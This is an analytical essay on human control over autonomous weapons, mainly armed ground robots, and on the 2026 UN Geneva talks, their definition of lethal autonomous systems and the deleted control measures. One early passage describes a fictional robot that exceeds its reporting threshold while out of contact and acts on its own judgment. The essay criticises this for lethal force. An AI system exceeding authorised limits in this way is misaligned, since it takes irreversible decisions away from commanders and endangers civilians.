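There is a good argument for exercising human control in advance, when planning how the robot will be used. A commander who spends an afternoon with maps, lawyers and patrol reports may judge better than an operator with eight seconds to decide. An order that forbids the robot to fire within 500 metres of an occupied house could protect a farmer living there more reliably than any button an operator could press. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations if they followed planning steps like NATO's and people kept the critical decisions about when and how to use them.

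The paper's main example is less reassuring. A fictional UGV carries a wounded soldier to hospital on a route the commander chose from three options. The robot must report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. When a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 percent, the robot's message fails to get through and it takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves, noting that the robot exceeded its risk threshold to serve the wider mission. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative an officer would want from a human subordinate.

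Human control over lethal force requires some limits that a robot cannot relax, whatever it calculates about the commander's wishes. A commander can approve a detour afterwards because the robot can still turn round, but a fatal shot cannot be reversed. Initiative that is acceptable in a detour would be a serious failure if an armed robot left its permitted area while out of contact and shot someone it took for a soldier.

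Hepworth and colleagues also define meaningful human control narrowly, as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene. The accounts of Ekelhof and of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already include control through planning. Whether planners can know enough is still disputed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt it, and cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to consider. These considerations include whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, whether anyone could switch it off in time, and how well its operators are trained. A commander who signs the order without knowing these things has no more control than the busy operator.

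### The argument from survival

Ukraine is short of soldiers and is fighting a larger invader that jams its radio links. A robot that can shoot without a link might hold a trench that several soldiers would otherwise die defending. If the army loses, the civilians behind it come under occupation. Hoskins has criticized human supervision, but he told UNITED24 Media that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

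The same article reports that Ukrainian forces may already have gone further, though with aerial drones rather than ground robots. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, described ten drones that flew near Bakhmut about two years earlier with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. Operators later inspected the area with other drones and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. His statements are the only evidence for this. The Defence Ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets.

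*How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank Cep, argues that if one side accepts ethical limits and the other doesn't, the restrained side puts itself at a disadvantage without making the war more humane. Cep therefore considers reforms based on meaningful human control strategically defensible only when states can verify each other's commitments.

These arguments are strong against a rule that would stop a robot firing at soldiers in a trench line with no civilians nearby because its link had failed, but much weaker near a village. IHL binds defenders and aggressors alike, so a just cause does not remove the duty to spare civilians. A farmer in eastern Ukraine, one of the people the army is fighting to protect, is also safer if Ukrainian robots hold fire, whatever Russian robots do. Kokhanovskyy's "everything" is acceptable only if somebody has good grounds for believing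 that everyone the drone can see is a lawful target.

### Dignity and the particular case

Other objections concern the respect owed to the people targeted, regardless of how many a robot kills by mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes decisions over life and death as a power "previously reserved for humans". On this view, a person is owed at least another person's recognition that a human life is at stake. According to Horowitz and Scharre, the philosopher Peter Asaro traces the requirement for human control to rights of dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow argues that soldiers owe even their enemies a form of respect that autonomous weapons fail to convey.

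*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) answers that widely accepted weapons are no different. An artillery crew shelling a grid square knows nothing about the people in it, and the F-16 pilot never sees the compound. This is a strong reply, because anyone who accepts those weapons needs a further reason to reject a robot on grounds of dignity. The busy operator's approval would hardly supply the missing respect. A defender of dignity can answer that artillery is also troubling, but few armies would accept the limits on artillery that this implies.

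The claim that lawful killing requires judgement of the particular case has firmer legal support. Article 36 pointed out in a 2013 paper that no formula determines when expected civilian harm becomes excessive. Lawyers and states disagree about what to count and how to treat uncertainty, and the law develops as people argue over their decisions. Its rules also have force because people choose to follow them when they could do otherwise. Article 36 therefore wants "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings for each individual attack". Eight seconds is little time to deliberate, so many shots that a person approves would also fail this standard.

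Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a related argument that nobody can write moral reasoning down as rules, and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, rejects both this argument and Sparrow's responsibility gap on the grounds that they rest on an incoherent idea of the weapon. If the robot makes no real decisions, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and sent it. This reply works well for a robot with narrow limits, but less well when the robot meets a situation that the people who set those limits never imagined.

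### What a perfectly accurate weapon would settle

If engineers built a robot that recognised every civilian, every surrender and every soldier too badly hurt to fight, Arkin would be right about distinction, since no soldier could do better. Much of the argument about responsibility would disappear, because the robot would kill nobody by mistake and no operator would be blamed for its errors. If it killed a civilian, somebody would have ordered it to. A country fighting for survival could also let the robot keep firing while its communications were jammed, without endangering civilians.

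These disputes are therefore largely about competence, and evidence could narrow them. The most useful evidence would compare how often soldiers, remote operators and autonomous robots target the wrong person in the same conditions, but nobody has published such a comparison.

Proportionality would remain in dispute even then. People who know all the facts of an attack may still disagree about whether the harm to civilians was excessive, and a weapon can only be accurate about questions that have a right answer. The objection that autonomous killing violates human dignity would also remain, since it doesn't depend on the weapon making mistakes.

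Accuracy also would not settle whether to kill a lawful target. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, wrote that he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along the top of a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, and a perfectly accurate robot with orders to fire at enemy soldiers would have shot him. A commander could order the robot to spare anyone who is running away, but could not list in advance every detail that might make a person hold fire.

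## International negotiations over human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system and on measures for keeping people in control of such systems. The agreement is not legally binding, and in November the governments failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

### The convention and its consensus rule

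The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its main text is mostly procedural, and separate protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would probably take the form of another protocol.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the drafting. Despite the group's name, any party can send a delegation, and the Red Cross, campaigners and academics can speak. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements could therefore end up in a treaty, a political declaration or nothing at all. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador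 Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text as the talks went on.

The group decides by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes a common criticism that this has allowed some participants to prevent progress. One advantage of the rule is that no text can pass unless the military powers most likely to build these weapons accept it. But those powers can insist on deletions before they agree, and their bargaining position gets stronger as the deadline approaches.

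As the last session ran out of time on the evening of Friday 4 September, the chair suggested that delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. They finished in the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), but the session's report is dated Friday.

### Which robots the agreed description covers

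Under paragraph 25 of the report, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines at least one weapon with technological components "operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of killing someone by doing so, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

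For ground robots, the most important word is "capable". Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair stated for the record that this word refers to what a system can do, not to its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. Some delegations had proposed wording based on purpose, but the group did not adopt it, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

On that reading, a UGV that can fire by itself falls within paragraph 25 even if its operator approves every shot, because the paragraph's closing words describe what the robot is capable of. A robot with an automatic mode has that capability even when the mode is off. This answers a government that might object that the closing words do not fit because the operator does intervene. The US directive, by contrast, gives weight to how people intend to use the weapon.

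| Robot | Within paragraph 25? |
|---|---|
| A person steers, aims and fires | No |
| Software highlights figures and aims, but the gun cannot fire without approval | No |
| Fires unless the operator vetoes the shot | Yes |
| Operators approve every shot, but the robot has an automatic mode | Yes, on the chair's reading |
| Fires at any "armed person" in a field for two hours | Yes |

It is unclear from the chair's explanation whether a robot would count as an autonomous weapon if its automatic mode is locked. The lock might be a setting that the crew can change, a code that only the manufacturer has, or the absence of a few lines of software. A sensible test would be whether the crew could make the robot fire on its own using what they have in the field. If the possibility of a future update were enough to qualify, nearly every robot with recognition software and a motorised gun would count,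 because an engineer could connect the two.

A robot that falls within paragraph 25 is subject to the report's other provisions, but is not unlawful for that reason alone. An army therefore could not avoid those provisions by promising that a person will always give the command to fire.

The paragraph also deals with groups of targets. If personnel have picked out a particular formation, it counts as a "specific group of targets". If they give the robot only a category and the robot selects which members to attack, it remains within the description. By implication, a robot that can fire only at four soldiers whom its operator watched enter a barn would be outside the description, while one told to attack "armed people in the field" would be inside it. The chair did not say how the description applies if the four soldiers leave the barn and mix with other people.

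The wording about loss of life excludes fewer weapons than it seems to, because the chair said that "capable" also applies to the manner of engagement. A machine gun that an army uses only against drones would still count if the robot could also kill a person with it. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a broader definition that covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, including one that only damages objects.

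#### Sari's objections

Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but considers paragraph 25 a mixed success. He first objects to the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which limited the system to parts the weapon needed to work. That would exclude a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new phrase means much the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, because sensors, analysis software and weapons can operate together in a loose network whose components change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then determine in advance which combination made up the weapon.

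Sari's second objection is that "capable" could cover equipment that is not a weapon. If a sensor could feed data to an autonomous weapon, a state might have to treat the sensor as part of the weapon and give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. Sari does not think such a wide scope is necessarily a mistake, but it is unclear whether the delegates intended it.

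Both objections apply when an unarmed drone finds a target, a program at a command post ranks it, and a ground robot fires at it. Reviewing only the robot would miss the ranking program. But if the drone also serves twenty other units, its owners could hardly repeat a weapons review every time one of those units bought a new gun. The old wording would have made the boundary easier to draw, but it might have left out the ranking program.

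The wide wording also has a large gap, because it covers neither the ranking program nor the robot if the program sends its three figures to an operator and the gun cannot fire without approval. SIPRI pointed out that an earlier draft would not have covered AI that only advises people on targets, as Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, and the adopted wording appears not to cover it either. It would therefore exclude a robot whose operator has eight seconds to accept the software's choice, unless the robot could also fire without approval.

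### How the wording on the human role changed

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) contains the fullest version of the human-control measures. The draft, dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase omits the word "meaningful" and lets the amount of control vary with the circumstances.

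In the adopted report, the phrase has become "control and human judgment". In its 1 September statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. In the new order, "human" clearly describes only "judgment", so a government could argue that software may supply some of the control. That is reasonable if the software keeps a robot from leaving its permitted area, but the phrase would lose much of its meaning if the software also decided whether a figure was a soldier.

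Other provisions changed as well:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Use only against "military objects" | Gone by July 2026 |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring systems that cannot be used lawfully | Removed on 3 September |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Cut from the adopted report |
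| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Required in the July draft, cut from the adopted report |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References cut from the adopted report |

In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained why the manufacturing rule was removed. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. It could matter a great deal for ground robots, because a rule on transfer could stop a manufacturer from exporting a robot, while a rule on use applies only once the robot is in the field.

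Delegates found it harder to agree on predictability. Britain told the group that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms without distinct legal meanings, and Australia wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", according to another United Nations transcript. Ukraine, which probably has more experience with armed ground robots than any other state present, supported the requirement. Its delegate called the wording "ordinary common sense" and said that any responsible user must want a reliable and predictable system.

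Britain was right that the terms needed explaining, but a text can explain them without setting a number. It could require an army to know how often its robot picks the wrong person in the conditions where it will be used. According to the chair, the adopted report requires that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander might satisfy this with a general briefing on how the robot works, without learning its error rate in specific conditions, such as at dusk.

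Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for the weaker text. It also reports that the final version refers only to international humanitarian law, not international law as a whole. The chair described the standard slightly differently, as international law applicable in armed conflict. If human rights law is excluded, the text offers less guidance for robots that police or occupying forces use away from the fighting.

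### What the measures would require of a ground robot

Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not include the limits on use, the deactivation rule or the measures on automation bias. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair also told a preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people are to exercise control. These three provisions therefore probably remain in the report in some form. The December draft shows what they would involve.

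#### Limits on where, when and how often it fires

The draft called for states to limit what types of targets a system can engage autonomously, where, for how long and how many times. A commander might limit the robot at the tree line to armoured vehicles in the field east of the road, between ten and midnight, with no more than three engagements before a person has to authorise more.

The last limit could prevent most mistaken attacks, though it would not save the first farmer. In the earlier example with the middle threshold, the software raised about 48 alerts, of which 29 were false. A robot that fired at everything it flagged would attack all 29 wrong targets. If it had to stop after three engagements, it would attack about two of them before somebody checked what it was doing.

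The draft set none of these numbers, so a state could permit 500 engagements over a month and claim to have set a limit. The measure is useful mainly because someone has to choose the figures, and an investigator can later ask that person to justify them.

#### No major change to the mission without a person

Under the December draft, a system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning in the field. For example, a robot could drive round a fallen tree, but it could not on its own extend its permitted area to include a village or add pick-up trucks to its target list.

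It is less clear whether the rule covers the score at which the software raises an alert. If a robot learned from a quiet night to lower that threshold, the false alerts in the earlier example could rise from 29 to 98 for every 1,000 objects. The area, period and target class would stay the same, so a manufacturer might argue that the mission had not changed. But the lower threshold would affect the people in the field more than a 20-metre shift in the robot's boundary.

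On the last day, Türkiye recorded its understanding that this measure still lets a system act autonomously within parameters that a person has already authorised, including for navigation and "self-protection". Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection could mean backing away from an attacker or shooting anyone who approaches with something that looks like a weapon, such as a farmer with a hoe.

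#### Deactivation in time

The draft required that people can deactivate a system in a timely manner "and/or" that the system can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a robot with a timer that switches it off at midnight would comply even if an enemy jammed its link at ten and nobody could stop it for the next two hours. A stricter rule for ground robots would require the gun to stop when the link fails, but a commander holding a trench under jamming would object to that requirement.

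"Timely" is also hard to satisfy once the gun is firing, since a supervisor would need about two seconds to stop a burst.

#### Testing

The December draft called for testing that included "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. Mexico, Australia and Ukraine had defended the word "realistic" in September, while Britain proposed simulations only "when necessary", since other kinds of test might be enough. Ukraine's delegate said the simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. For an armed UGV, they would have to include dusk, partial cover and civilians carrying tools, not only dummy vehicles on a range. None of these proposals set a maximum error rate, so an army could field a robot that had performed poorly in a realistic test, as long as its lawyers considered the use lawful.

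#### Automation bias

Under the draft text, states should also prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Ukraine wanted to replace "should" with "must", because it regards reducing this bias as a precaution that the law already requires in an attack. An army could comply by training operators on false alarms.

But the measure applies only to systems covered by paragraph 25, which leaves out many of the robots for which it would be most useful. Operators are most exposed to automation bias when they approve targets nominated by software, and the paragraph does not cover robots that work only in this way. If a robot fires without approval, no operator judges the individual shot, so the bias can affect only the people who decide where to send the robot and how far to trust it.

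### What governments and campaigners want

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The second would limit autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

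The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous fire at people would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing, because soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police would adopt such weapons and that armed groups would acquire them. The second rule deals with objects that, unlike tanks, are military only for a while. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but by the time a robot finds the bus it may be taking villagers to market.

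These rules would greatly affect ground robots, most of which carry machine guns for use against infantry. Such a robot could still shoot at soldiers if a person approved each shot and it had no automatic mode for use against people. A robot with such a mode would break the ban even if its operators never used it, because the ICRC's wording covers a system's design as well as its use. The proposal fits the evidence that software recognises large vehicles in clear view far better than it recognises distant people. It would mainly disadvantage an army that is short of soldiers and wants a robot to hold off infantry while the link to its operator is jammed.

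The ICRC nevertheless urged states to accept the July draft, which contained neither rule, as a strong enough basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch also wants a ban on targeting people but told delegates that the ban could wait until negotiations began. Both hoped that an imperfect text would lead to a treaty, but the September deletions made it weaker than the draft they had endorsed.

The *United States* favours national guidelines over binding international rules, and sought flexibility in the text on how people exercise judgement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. The American delegate was conciliatory in the meeting itself, saying on 3 September that the draft was a robust enough basis for further work and that the remaining task was to state the law accurately for countries that have joined different treaties. This concern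 is legitimate, since the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I. But it can also justify many deletions, because any measure that goes further than existing law would misstate it.

Russia opposes new rules more openly. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that there were no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with international humanitarian law but thinks each state should decide what form it takes. Under that approach, each government could decide for itself whether the operator with four robots and eight seconds is exercising human control.

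China supports developing rules within the convention and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to everyone. This position is compatible with either a treaty or years of further talks. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument and said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control over a weapon.

Austria, one of the states that want a treaty, warned the preparatory meeting that differing national approaches could undermine international law. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and said that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues. Britain took a middle position, seeking a new mandate that would preserve the consensus.

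Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, put the number at more than 70 by August 2026. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 were parties to the convention. Those 70 are about 55 percent of the parties, enough to win a majority vote but not enough under a consensus rule.

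The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution there. In 2025 a resolution in its disarmament committee called on the convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). The Assembly cannot require them to do so.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties held their seventh review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The GGE had recommended that the conference endorse the September text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Its count may not be directly comparable with the earlier 76, because a state can favour a binding instrument in principle without agreeing to negotiate one from a particular draft.

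The conference's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate for treaty negotiations, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. On 20 November the parties instead decided that the GGE should continue drafting until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). They left the group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding.

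This goes slightly further than another round of discussion, because the group has a text to develop and a question it must answer. But if the group continues to decide by consensus, a state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can also block a recommendation for one in 2028. Meanwhile, armies will keep buying and modifying ground robots, and states that have already fielded one with an automatic mode will have more reason to resist a rule against it.

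States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, since no opponent could veto it, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier treaties.
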